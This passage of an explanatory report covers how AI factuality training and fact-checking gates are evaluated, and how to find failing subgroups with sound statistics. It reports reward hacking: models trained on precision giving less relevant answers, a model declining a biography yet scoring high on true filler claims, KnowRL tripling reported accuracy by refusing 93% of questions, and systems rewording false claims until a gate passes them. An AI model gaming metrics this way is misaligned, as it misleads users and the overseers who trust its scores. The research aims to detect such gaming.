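| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
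| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but GPT-4o preferred the new answers only 43.5% of the time. The number of supported claims also rose, from 23.5 to 30.0, so missing detail can't explain this. The researchers conclude that the answers had become less relevant. When they added the reward for detail, precision and the number of supported claims both rose further, while the win rate fell to 36.9%. A gate that measured only precision and recall would rank this model first, although its answers did worst in the comparison.

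The model may have kept its answers detailed because of the 1 in the denominator of S/(T + 1). A single correct claim scores only 1/2, while 30 correct claims score 30/31. When the team instead trained the model to imitate the most precise of ten answers to each question, precision rose by 10.9 points, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Plain precision gives no credit for extra claims. The two training methods also differ in other ways, so the denominator may be only part of the reason.

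Rewarding precision and relevance together raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept precision 23.1 points above the untrained model's. Adding the relevance reward lowered precision by only 1.6 points.

The higher win rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reward and the test both relied on a language model to compare an answer with the original model's. The team used a different judge for the test, so the model did not merely learn one judge's quirks. But different language models can share biases, such as favoring a certain style, and no people rated the answers.

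The average win rate of 54.4% also hides differences between the six question sets. The win rate was 65.2% on LongFact, 59.8% on biographies and between 47.1% and 52.8% on the other four. The team had used example questions from LongFact to generate its training questions, which may explain the high win rate on that set. Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult questions, had the lowest win rate but the largest improvement in precision, from 22.2% to 54.8%.

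### Five methods on the same test

Developers usually choose the model, questions and checker used to test their own method. To compare methods fairly, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of five published methods, including Chen's, and gave all five versions the same tests. None produced a general gain over the original model.

For long answers, they also used a language model to remove claims that did not help answer the question. The table leaves out FAITH because its answers were so short.

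| Training method | Biographies | Relevant claims only | General questions | Relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| Chen's method | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |

Removing irrelevant claims lowers factual precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general questions. On general questions, Chen's method had the highest precision before this filtering but lower precision than the untrained model after it. Neither difference from the untrained model is statistically significant, so the reversal could be due to chance.

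The true effect of irrelevant claims is probably smaller than these drops, because the filter also removed many relevant claims. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed the filter's judgment for 99% of the claims it had kept as relevant but only 55% of those it had removed as irrelevant.

The results are weak evidence of how well Chen's method works at full strength, because the reproduction used only 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In a first run, which left out the relevance reward, precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, compared with a rise from 25.9% to 47.1% in the original work. The table shows a second run, which included the relevance reward and gave similar results. The researchers trained each of the five methods only once.

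Other evidence suggests that the result depends on the model. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) also trained models with a factuality reward based on Chen's work. The average F1 score on five sets of questions rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B but fell slightly, from 65.6 to 65.2, for Qwen3-8B. The Llama gain shows that this training can raise F1, but the answers may not have improved as much, because F1 gives full credit to irrelevant claims.

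Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies written after training with Chen's method. They call this reward hacking, or gaming the reward. But the other methods that produce long answers had such claims in up to 46% of their biographies, so we can't conclude from the 36% that Chen's reward caused them.

The rewards for individual answers are better evidence of a weakness. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do in general. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision part of the reward and 0 on the relevance part, which could have added at most 0.1. A model could therefore earn a high reward without answering the question, although the training run was too short to show whether it would learn to do so.

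### Scoring higher by refusing

In the Diego Suarez answer, the model declines the question and makes true claims instead. As shown earlier, a plain refusal can also raise a score if the metric leaves refusals out. The clearest case in the reproduction is KnowRL, whose developers report accuracy only on the questions the model answers. Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 short factual questions.

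| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy | 2.00% | 5.71% |
| Questions refused | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct answers out of 500 | 9 | 2 |

The score nearly tripled while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The reward used in training gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns 3p − 1 on average, so refusing earns more whenever p is below two thirds. Other parts of the reward also matter, but this part strongly favours refusing on questions that a model gets right 2% of the time.

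Such a reward does not always lead to mass refusal. In four of the team's own training runs with KnowRL, the model ended up refusing about 97% to 100% of training questions, but in a fifth run, which followed the published recipe more closely, refusals stayed at about 0.2%. The fifth run began with supervised training and used a lower learning rate, which means the model changed less at each step.

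F1@K does penalise refusals, even when refusing is right, since an answer without supported claims has no recall. When Luo and colleagues tested a method that trains models to abstain, the average F1 score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 61.5 to 24.2.

### Claims that the gate judges badly

So far, the gate could have judged every claim correctly, but in practice it also makes mistakes. The most important figure for release decisions is its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong claims that it lets through.

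The share of unsupported claims that a checker accepts depends on more than how often its approvals are correct. Amatya and colleagues found that people agreed with 97% of the checker's acceptances and 65% of its rejections, counting only cases where both annotators agreed. Suppose the checker accepts 620 of 1,000 claims, roughly its rate on the general questions. About 19 of the accepted claims and 247 of the 380 rejected ones would then lack support. The checker would therefore accept 19 of the 266 unsupported claims, or about 7%. If it accepted only 350 of 1,000, roughly its rate on biographies, the same percentages would give about 2%.

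Both estimates are rough because the annotators agreed on only 78% of claims, and the clear cases are probably easier for the checker too. The audit also combined all kinds of claims, so it gives no separate rate for numbers or dates.

Claims with numbers and dates often need details that the text leaves out. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for making fact-checking more rigorous, points out that programs that make a claim understandable on its own usually replace words such as "it" or "there". This does not settle which period, population, measure or version of the data the claim refers to. For example, "unemployment fell to 4.1%" might be true of the first published estimate for March but false of the revised figure, or true of one age group only. A gate that finds "4.1%" in a passage about unemployment could accept the claim in all of these cases.

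A gate can also pass a false multi-step claim because it finds support for each part separately. Suppose one trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure, and another study finds fewer strokes among people with lower blood pressure. A report then states that trials have shown the drug to prevent strokes. A checker that compares the claim with short passages can find the drug, the blood pressure and the strokes, even though no trial has tested whether the drug prevents strokes.

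*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how well checkers handle claims of this sort in long AI-written research reports. It introduced a checker that uses the whole report as context, searches for documents and generates follow-up questions about each one. This checker was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, an earlier checker designed for simpler facts. This is good evidence that results on simple claims don't carry over to specialist reports. The size of the gap is less certain, because checkers had proposed some of the corrections to the test's answers, which may favour a checker with similar reasoning. Accuracy also combines false acceptances with false rejections.

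Specialist claims are hard to test because even experts label them unreliably. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check reports in their own fields and hid claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists labeled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. A perfect gate tested against labels with that accuracy would appear to be right only 60.8% of the time.

Four in five of the hidden claims were wrong, most of them because the researchers had inserted a realistic error. The specialists mislabeled 39.2% of the hidden claims, so they must have mislabeled at least 24% of the wrong ones, even if they also mislabeled every correct one. Their accuracy later rose to 90.9% when they reviewed evidence that AI checkers had gathered, so at least part of their difficulty was in finding and combining sources.

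### Rewording a claim until it passes

Suppose 90% of wrong claims are of ordinary kinds and the gate lets through 2% of them. The other 10% are multi-step claims, and the gate lets through 50% of those. Its overall false acceptance rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%, which a developer might consider acceptable even though the gate misses half of the wrong multi-step claims.

Suppose the system that writes the text rewords each rejected claim and resubmits it, with up to three attempts in total. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance p of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − p)³.

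| Wrong claims | Share of all wrong claims | Accepted at the first attempt | Accepted within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 2% | 5.9% |
| Multi-step | 10% | 50% | 87.5% |
| All | 100% | 6.8% | 14.0% |

The overall rate has doubled even though the gate is the same. A developer who tests the gate by submitting each claim once will still measure 6.8%. The calculation assumes that the claim stays wrong after rewording. If the system corrects the claim or replaces it with a more cautious one, the retry is useful.

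Retries can also help true claims pass. If a gate rejects 20% of true claims, three independent attempts reduce this to 0.8%. In Amatya's audit, people judged about a third of the rejected claims to have support. This gives developers a good reason to allow retries, but they need to weigh that benefit against the extra wrong claims that pass.

A threshold for the whole text makes retries more harmful. Suppose a text has 18 true claims, all of which the gate accepts, and two wrong multi-step claims. The text passes a 95% threshold if the gate accepts at least one of the two wrong claims. The chance of passing is 75% with one attempt per claim and 98.4% with three.

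Real attempts are rarely independent. If the gate's verdict depends only on a claim's meaning, rewording has no effect, and the rates stay at 2%, 50% and 6.8%. In intermediate cases, some claims may pass more easily than others. If half of the wrong multi-step claims have an 80% chance of passing at each attempt and the other half have a 20% chance, an average of 50% still pass on the first attempt, but only 74% pass within three attempts.

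Dependence between attempts can also let more wrong claims through than independent attempts would. If the gate explains why it rejected a claim, the writing system can revise the next version to address that objection. Suppose a wrong multi-step claim has a 50% chance of passing at the first attempt, 70% at the second and 90% at the third. The gate then accepts 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 98.5% of these claims within three attempts.

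A developer can measure the effect by submitting several wordings of each claim known to be wrong. Kekatos and colleagues note that automated fact-checkers generally don't record whether a reworded claim would have received the same verdict. Results also vary without rewording. When Amatya and colleagues ran their checker twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

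### Giving important claims more weight

Factual precision counts every claim equally, including the answer to the user's question. If a text makes 22 claims and only that answer is wrong, its precision is 95.5%, so it passes a 95% threshold.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 6,733 questions. A language model answered each question in a paragraph, then wrote one version with the most important fact removed and another with that fact made false. For example, one altered answer called the Apache leader Geronimo a leader of the Sioux. GPT-4o also labeled each claim as vital, somewhat important or less important to the question, without considering whether it was true.

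The table shows results for questions with a single answer. Vital recall is the share of essential facts from the source documents that the answer contains.

| | Original answer | Key fact removed | Key fact made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision, all claims | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Factual precision, vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Vital recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Making the key fact false lowers ordinary precision by only 6 points but vital precision by 24. The original answers had about 22 claims, and only about four were vital, so one error lowers vital precision far more. Removing the key fact hardly changes either kind of precision. A gate therefore needs a list of facts that the answer should contain, or a system can pass by leaving out uncertain claims.

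A stricter gate could block any text with an unsupported vital claim. In this experiment, that rule would have blocked 89.5% of the answers with a false key fact, but also 45.0% of the original answers. Some of those originals probably contained serious errors and should have been blocked. Even so, a gate that blocks almost half of normal answers would be hard to use in practice.

A compromise is to count every claim but give vital ones more weight. Wanner and colleagues do not specify how large the weights should be, and the right size depends on the question. If four of a text's 22 claims are vital, one false vital claim brings the score below 95% when vital claims have a weight of just over 1.1. In a typical answer to an open-ended request, such as a biography, GPT-4o labeled about 11 of 29 claims as vital. The weight would then have to exceed 2 for one false vital claim to have the same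 effect.

The facts in an answer to an open-ended request also have no clear order of importance. A biography includes a person's birthplace, occupation and achievements, and readers can reasonably disagree about which matters most. For these requests, making the key fact false lowered vital precision by only 7 points, from 82.7% to 75.4%, and ordinary precision by 5 points.

Weights can create a new way to game the score if the metric rewards only coverage of important points. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a weighted checklist of what each answer should include. The model covered more of the checklist, but its answers became longer and less accurate, and they won only 10.6% of comparisons with the original model's. The researchers then added a precision term that counts a sentence only if it is correct and necessary. Sentences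 that address the same checklist item share one point, so repeating an item earns nothing extra. The win rate rose to 68.0%.

Deciding what is necessary was the less reliable part of that method. The language models that Ryu and colleagues considered as graders agreed with stronger models only moderately about necessity, but more closely about factual correctness. A claim can also be unimportant to the question and still cause harm if it is wrong. In an answer about the history of a medicine, the usual dose is a minor detail, but a wrong dose could hurt a reader who takes the medicine.

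## How to find a failing category and tell it from chance

In the examples so far, somebody already suspected the right category. A radiologist noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, and investors had long known that very small companies are a special case. A verifier who receives an unfamiliar system has to find the weak category and then show that its low score is not just due to chance.

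### Categories known in advance

The easiest categories to find come from metadata, the facts already recorded about each case, such as a patient's age, a company's sector or the language of a question. People who read a few hundred wrong answers often find others, because they notice that many of the errors have something in common. Some categories, such as medicine doses, deserve their own score because mistakes there are so harmful, even if the system has never made one.

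The verifier should write these categories down before looking at any scores. A score of 60% in a category chosen beforehand is much stronger evidence of a problem than 60% in the worst of a thousand categories.

Such a list misses failures that nobody anticipated. Bissoto and colleagues tested this by adding two artificial marks, a hospital tag and some bright vertical lines, to chest X-rays. In the training images, both marks appeared more often on X-rays of enlarged hearts, so a classifier could use them as shortcuts. The researchers then acted as if they knew only about the lines. Splitting the test images by lines revealed some difference in accuracy but missed a much larger one that involved the tag. Their program, which sorted X-rays into 15 groups without human labels, including any for the two marks, found groups with the larger difference.

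Groups found this way can be hard to interpret. On photographs of skin lesions, the program found a group of 738 in which the classifier was right only 5% of the time. Only 17 of these lesions were malignant, so the classifier must have called nearly all the harmless ones malignant. As with the X-rays, the program may have just grouped errors of one type. Lesions in the program's groups tended to share a colour or size, but splitting by those properties alone did not reveal such a large gap.

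### Searching combinations of attributes

A failure may affect only a combination of attributes, such as older patients scanned on one type of machine. There are usually too many combinations to check by hand. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, a verifier can define 87,440 categories using up to four conditions each.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, presented a fast program for this search. Its input is a table with one row per case, listing the case's attributes and the system's error on it. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes a simple version:

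1. Give each case an error of 1 if the system got it wrong and 0 if it got it right.
2. Form a category from each single attribute value, such as "male", and drop those with too few cases.
3. Score each category by its error rate and its size, with a setting that determines how much each counts, and keep the highest-scoring ones.
4. Combine two attributes, then three, and update the list after each round.
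5. Skip combinations that cannot qualify. If "male" has too few cases, for example, "male and over 80" does too.

The output is a ranked list of categories, each with its size and average error. Categories may overlap, so one patient can belong to both "over 80" and "old machine".

The program can only combine attributes that someone has recorded, so it would not have found the chest drains before the radiologist labelled them. It also tends to return small categories on which the system did badly by chance. Setting a minimum size does not prevent this, although the documentation for the SliceLine software, which requires at least 10 cases by default, says that a minimum "ensures statistical significance". Suppose a system gets 20% of all cases wrong and has no weak category. A category of 10 cases still has a 3.3% chance of containing five or more errors, so among 1,000 such categories about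 33 would appear to have an error rate of 50% or higher.

### Clustering internal representations

Before a neural network answers, it converts each input into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation. Inputs that the network treats alike have similar lists. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, in *No Subclass Left Behind*, used this in 2020 to search for weak categories without metadata. Their method, GEORGE, takes a collection of images with broad labels such as "malignant" and "benign" and works as follows:

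1. Train a network to predict the broad labels.
2. Take the numbers from the layer just before the answer and compress them into a shorter list.
3. Within each broad class, sort the images into clusters with similar numbers. The program chooses how many clusters to use by checking how well separated they are, then splits them further to look for small ones.
4. Compute the network's accuracy in each cluster.

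The network's answer depends only on these numbers. If two kinds of benign lesion produced the same numbers, the network would do equally well on both. A large gap in accuracy therefore means the numbers differ, so a clustering program may be able to separate the two kinds.

The researchers tested the method on datasets whose weak category they already knew, such as birds photographed against an unusual background, or blond men in a set of faces where most blond people are women.

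| Images | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the worst cluster | Accuracy in the worst true category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| Faces | 95.7% | 59.1% | 41.1% |

In all three collections, accuracy on the worst cluster is a much better warning of failure than overall accuracy. But for birds and faces it understates the failure, because the clusters also contain many images from outside the failing category. In every run on the faces, one cluster held at least 90% of the blond men, but blond men could make up as little as 13% of that cluster.

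Too few clusters hide a small failing category inside a larger cluster, while too many produce meaningless clusters whose scores are unstable and understate performance. Even a good cluster has no name, so a person has to look at its members and work out what they share.

Clustering can still reveal a failing category. In one skin cancer collection, many images of benign lesions contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. GEORGE separated the images without a patch, and in 60% of runs it split these into two further clusters. In one, 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with under 7% in the other, although nobody had told GEORGE which lesions needed one. The network's AUC was 0.956 overall but only 0.872 on the lesions that needed a biopsy.

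### Testing descriptions in words

Newer methods start with a description, which solves the naming problem. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, used a language model to label cases by any criterion a person can state. A verifier could ask it to mark every claim that compares two time periods, even if no metadata records which claims do.

The system can also propose the descriptions itself. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for programs that locate objects in photographs. Its input is the photographs, the program's correct and incorrect detections, and a description of the task.

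1. A language model lists conditions that might cause errors, using general knowledge and captions of sample images.
2. A model that takes both images and text rates how well each object fits each condition, from 0 to 1.
3. A program keeps the conditions for which errors become more common as the rating rises.

The method outputs descriptions of conditions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". To test it, three computer vision researchers defined 21 kinds of detection failure, and annotators matched individual errors to them. The method's 102 descriptions covered 90% of these kinds, and 74% of the descriptions were relevant to at least one kind. An earlier method that combined tags produced 3,666 categories. These covered 71% of the kinds, and only 36% of the categories were relevant to any of them.

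These figures probably overstate how well the new method works. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which descriptions were relevant and had also written the new method's descriptions. The researchers had also replaced all errors outside the defined categories with correct answers, so the test contained less noise than a real audit would.

The third step also protects only weakly against chance. The program sorts the objects by rating, fits a line to the errors in each of many overlapping windows, and keeps the steepest slope. Some windows can contain as few as five objects, and the steepest of many noisy slopes will often be steep by chance. A verifier should instead use the rank correlation with a significance test that Zhang and colleagues also tried. It worked about equally well, and its results remained stable after they corrected for the number of descriptions tested.

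*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) looks for failing categories in networks that first predict concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. It changes one predicted concept at a time to see which affect the answers most, then clusters the wrongly answered cases by their predictions for those concepts. It describes each cluster by the concepts that contributed most to forming it. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, it found that the network often misread a 3 on the right as a 2, an error the researchers had not planted.

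The method requires a network of this type and good concept labels. Its clusters contain only errors, so they don't give an error rate. For instance, the network got about 80% of land birds photographed on water right, and the clusters leave those correct answers out. To measure how serious a failure is, a verifier must find all the cases that fit the description, including those the network got right, and score them.

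### How well discovered categories match known ones

Konforti and colleagues compared several search methods on collections with known failures. One of them, Domino, which Bissoto's program simplifies, clusters cases using the true labels, the classifier's predictions and an outside model's representation of each image. The table gives two percentages for each method, both averaged over a collection's known failures. Precision@10 is the share of a discovered group's 10 most typical cases that belong to the known category. The other percentage is the same share calculated over the whole group.

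| Known failures | Domino | GEORGE | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on unusual backgrounds | 72% / 17% | 22% / 13% | 78% / 70% |
| Blond men, women with heavy makeup | 63% / 45% | 49% / 17% | 92% / 66% |
| Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 70% / 51% | 83% / 69% | 82% / 76% |
| Two combinations of digits | 44% / 20% | 17% / 9% | 95% / 90% |

Precision@10 can make a group look purer than it is. Someone looking at the 10 most typical birds in a group from Domino could probably guess the category, but only 17% of the whole group belongs to it, so the group's accuracy would mostly reflect other birds. CB-SLICE leads on this share partly because it clusters only errors, which removes many unrelated cases.

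Scores from different papers are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues report that Domino reached a Precision@10 of 100% on the bird collection, while Konforti and colleagues got 53% to 72%. One likely reason is that Konforti's team searched images from the training set, where birds on unusual backgrounds are rare.

Failing categories seem harder to find in medical images. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) planted three kinds of failure in chest X-ray classifiers and searched 300 test images for each. They compared a version of Domino with simply counting how many of the misclassified images had the planted property.

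| Cause of the failure | All errors | Images only | Best combination of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading link with medical devices | 47% | 57% | 64% |
| Too few side-view images in training | 30% | 62% | 91% |
| Wrong training labels | 67% | 67% | 74% |

The best result, 91%, came from metadata alone, because it recorded whether an X-ray was a side view. For failures caused by wrong labels, searching the images was no better than looking at all the errors. A verifier may get worse results than these, because the researchers let the program form up to five groups and reported the one that best matched the planted failure. A verifier could not pick that group without already knowing what the failure was.

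### How many cases a score needs

If a system gets a share p of n cases right, an approximate 95% interval for its true accuracy is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a system gets 80% of 50 cases in a category right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 69% to 91%, using the normal approximation. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 points takes about 246 cases, so 20 categories need about 4,900 labelled cases. Halving the width again would take four times as many.

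A verifier who draws cases at random would need about 24,600 of them to get 246 from a category that makes up 1% of the total. It takes less work to select cases by category before labelling them, then weight each category by its true share when computing the overall score.

The formula fails for rates near 0% or 100%. If a fact-checking gate accepts none of 50 wrong claims, the formula gives an interval of zero width, but a gate that accepts 5.8% of wrong claims has a 5% chance of accepting none of the 50. As a rule of thumb, zero errors in n cases are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3/n.

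Comparing a system before and after tuning takes fewer cases if both versions answer the same ones. Suppose that on 246 cases, tuning turns 20 right answers into wrong ones and 8 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy falls by 12/246, or 4.9 points. Only the 28 cases that changed contribute to the standard error, which is about (√28)/246, or 2.2 points. The fall is 2.3 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level. With two separate samples of 246 cases and the same accuracies, the standard error would be about 3.8 points, and the same fall could easily be chance.

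### False alarms from many categories

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is wrong. With 20 independent categories and no real failure, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Chance also lowers the worst-category score. If a system's true accuracy is 80% in each of 20 categories and the verifier tests 50 cases in each, the lowest score will average about 69%. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which presented an earlier search program called Slice Finder, warned that some categories look bad by chance when a program searches many.

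The simplest protection against chance findings is to search for categories in one set of cases and confirm them in another. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) gives an example from a test of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on the LongBench v2 benchmark. In the cases used for the search, the model's error rate was 36 points lower on questions with many named entities than on the others. In the confirmation cases, the difference was only 5 points. The search had probably exaggerated the difference, though this doesn't prove that named entities have no effect.

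The verifier must fix the definition of a category before confirming that the category fails. For a cluster, this means fixing the rule that assigns new cases to it. Bissoto and colleagues did this when they formed groups on one set of images and measured accuracy on another. If the verifier changes the definition after seeing the confirmation results, further confirmation requires new cases.

A stricter test also protects against false alarms. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the category had no real effect. Suppose that, of 20 categories tested, five have p-values of 0.0004, 0.003, 0.008, 0.018 and 0.04, and the other 15 have p-values above 0.1. With a 5% cut-off, all five count as failures. The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0025, and only one category still counts. This keeps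 the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real failures.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the average share of accepted findings that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position r with q × r/20, where q is the false discovery rate the verifier will tolerate. It finds the last p-value that is at or below its threshold, then accepts that finding and all those before it. In the example, this accepts two categories at q = 5% and four at q = 10%. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of related ones.

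How strict the threshold should be depends on what people will do with a finding. If they will only read 30 more cases, a false alarm does little harm, and q = 10% or even 20% is reasonable. Withdrawing a system requires stronger evidence.

### Pooling estimates across categories

A verifier can also estimate a small category's score better by using results from the other categories. This method, called partial pooling, moves each category's score towards the overall average, and moves the scores of small categories further because they are less certain.

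Suppose the average accuracy is 80% and 20 categories of 50 cases each have scores with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Sampling error alone would produce about 5.7 points. Subtracting the variances (7.5² − 5.7²) leaves a true standard deviation of about 5 points. The weight on a category's own score is

true variance / (true variance + sampling variance) = 25 / (25 + 32) = 0.44.

A category that scored 60% therefore gets a pooled estimate of 80 − 0.44 × 20, or about 71%. If it had 500 cases, the weight would be 0.89 and the estimate 62%.

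Pooling makes a ranking of categories more reliable, because small categories no longer fill both ends of the list. But it assumes that true accuracies vary smoothly around the average. If 19 categories are nearly identical and one is failing, pooling will make the failure look milder. A verifier should collect more cases in any category with a low pooled estimate, and should not dismiss a bad score because pooling raised it.

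### Checking an audit with decoys

Repantis and colleagues also propose JANUS, a procedure that estimates how many findings chance would produce in a particular audit. It starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and cases split into a discovery set and a holdout set.

1. In the discovery set, compute the error rate for cases with each property minus the rate for cases without it.
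2. Create decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the cases. A decoy has the same number of "yes" cases as the real property but no connection to the errors.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which chance accounts for an estimated 10% or less of the selected properties.
4. Recompute the difference for those properties in the holdout set, and report a property only if the difference has the same sign and is at least 10 points.

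If L real properties and K decoys enter the comparison, and R properties and D decoys pass a threshold, the estimated share of false findings is

(L/K) × D / R.

With 10 properties, 200 decoys and six properties over the threshold, up to 12 decoys can pass before this exceeds 10%.

The researchers first tried the procedure on questions with a known difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a code in a set of tables, which took one lookup in some questions and three in others. It got 102 of 160 questions right, with error rates of 65% on questions that took three lookups and 7.5% on the rest. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. Five of the six involved questions that took three lookups, so they were one finding. The sixth was that the model made fewer errors when the rows it needed were near the ends of the tables.

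JANUS confirmed no failing categories on two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. SliceLine returned categories with high error rates on both, including one on LongBench v2 with 93% errors, compared with 51% across all 115 questions. That category combined three properties. If each property split the questions in half, the category would contain about 14 questions, and 13 errors in 14 have roughly a 1 in 1,500 chance of arising by luck. But the audit tested 41 properties on this benchmark, which can form up to 85,000 combinations of three, so a search would probably find a category that bad even if none of the properties affected the error rate.

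When an audit finds no weakness, that is weak evidence that none exists. The researchers simulated audits of the same sizes with one real weakness. When the true difference in error rates was 10 points, JANUS confirmed it in fewer than 4% of simulations. It confirmed the weakness in about 80% of simulations only when the difference was 36 to 37 points with the first two setups and 46 to 47 points with LongBench v2.

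The procedure also gave more false alarms than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The researchers measured false alarms by shuffling the errors among the cases, so that any finding was false.

| Audit | JANUS, discovery | JANUS, after holdout | Benjamini–Hochberg, discovery | Benjamini–Hochberg, after holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookups | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
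| LongBench v2 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

The figures are the chances of at least one false finding at q = 10%. The high rate for LongBench v2 comes largely from using too few decoys. When there are no real differences, the 41 properties and 100 decoys are like 141 draws from similar distributions, so the largest difference belongs to a property rather than a decoy about 41/141 = 29% of the time. No decoy passes a threshold set at that difference, so the estimated share of false findings is zero and the property is wrongly reported as a finding. With 1,000 decoys, the chance of a false finding fell to 9.8%.

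On the real results, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at q = 10% selected the same six properties, and it selected none on the benchmarks. A verifier has little reason to prefer decoys for yes-or-no properties, because a program can calculate exact p-values by considering every way of assigning the labels to the cases. The holdout check is the more useful part of the design, since it cut false alarms by about two thirds or more with both methods.

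### When groups contain different people

Even a low score that passes all these checks may not mean that the system handles the category badly. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will generally score differently across groups when the groups differ. Suppose symptoms put every patient in one group at either a 5% or a 95% risk of a disease, and every patient in another at either 30% or 70%. The best possible prediction from those symptoms is right for 95% of the first group and 70% of the second. More training data cannot close this gap, but another medical test might.

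When a system scores differently on two groups, a verifier can check whether their mix of cases explains the gap by reweighting the whole population to match one group's mix. Suppose a detector finds 95% of large collapsed lungs and 65% of small ones, in both men and women. If 80% of the men's cases are large and 40% of the women's are, it finds 89% of the men's cases and 77% of the women's. Reweighting all patients to the women's mix also gives 77%, so size explains the whole gap. If the detector had found only 70% of the women's cases, the reweighted score would be higher than the women's own, and size could not explain the whole gap.

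Which property to hold constant depends on how the groups differ, which the scores alone do not show. Pfohl and colleagues work out several cases for a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome.

| How the groups differ | What explains the gap |
|---|---|
| They have different inputs, but the same inputs mean the same risk in both | The inputs, such as symptoms |
| The condition is more common in one group but looks the same in both | Whether the person has the condition, if the model does not use group membership |
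| The same inputs mean different risks | Neither of these alone; the predicted risk does if the model is the best possible for each group |

A verifier can test whether the same inputs mean the same risk in every group by adding group membership to the inputs and checking whether predictions improve. The researchers did this with American census data, using race and ethnicity as the groups. Predictions of who had public health insurance improved for nearly every group, while predictions of who earned over $50,000 improved only slightly. As expected, differences in the other inputs explained more of the gaps between groups for income than for insurance.

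The paper acknowledges that the adjustment can make avoidable errors look unavoidable. Suppose the detector misses small collapsed lungs only because its developers gave it too few examples. The adjustment still attributes the gap between men and women to size, even though better training would reduce the gap and help women most. To tell avoidable errors from unavoidable ones, the verifier needs an estimate of what is achievable, for example from specialists who see the same images or from a model trained on more examples of small collapsed lungs. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the detector for women still needs the unadjusted 77%, because that is how often it will work for them.

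All of this assumes that the test cases represent the people who will use the system. Suppose doctors in one area order scans only for patients with severe symptoms. The test set then contains mostly large, easy cases from that area, and the detector scores well there even if it would miss many cases among the patients who weren't scanned. Pfohl and colleagues show that neither separate nor adjusted scores are reliable here without assumptions about how cases entered the data. A verifier can replace some of those assumptions with measurements by scanning a random sample of the patients whom doctors would not normally send.

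## How a verifier can keep the check reliable once its categories are known

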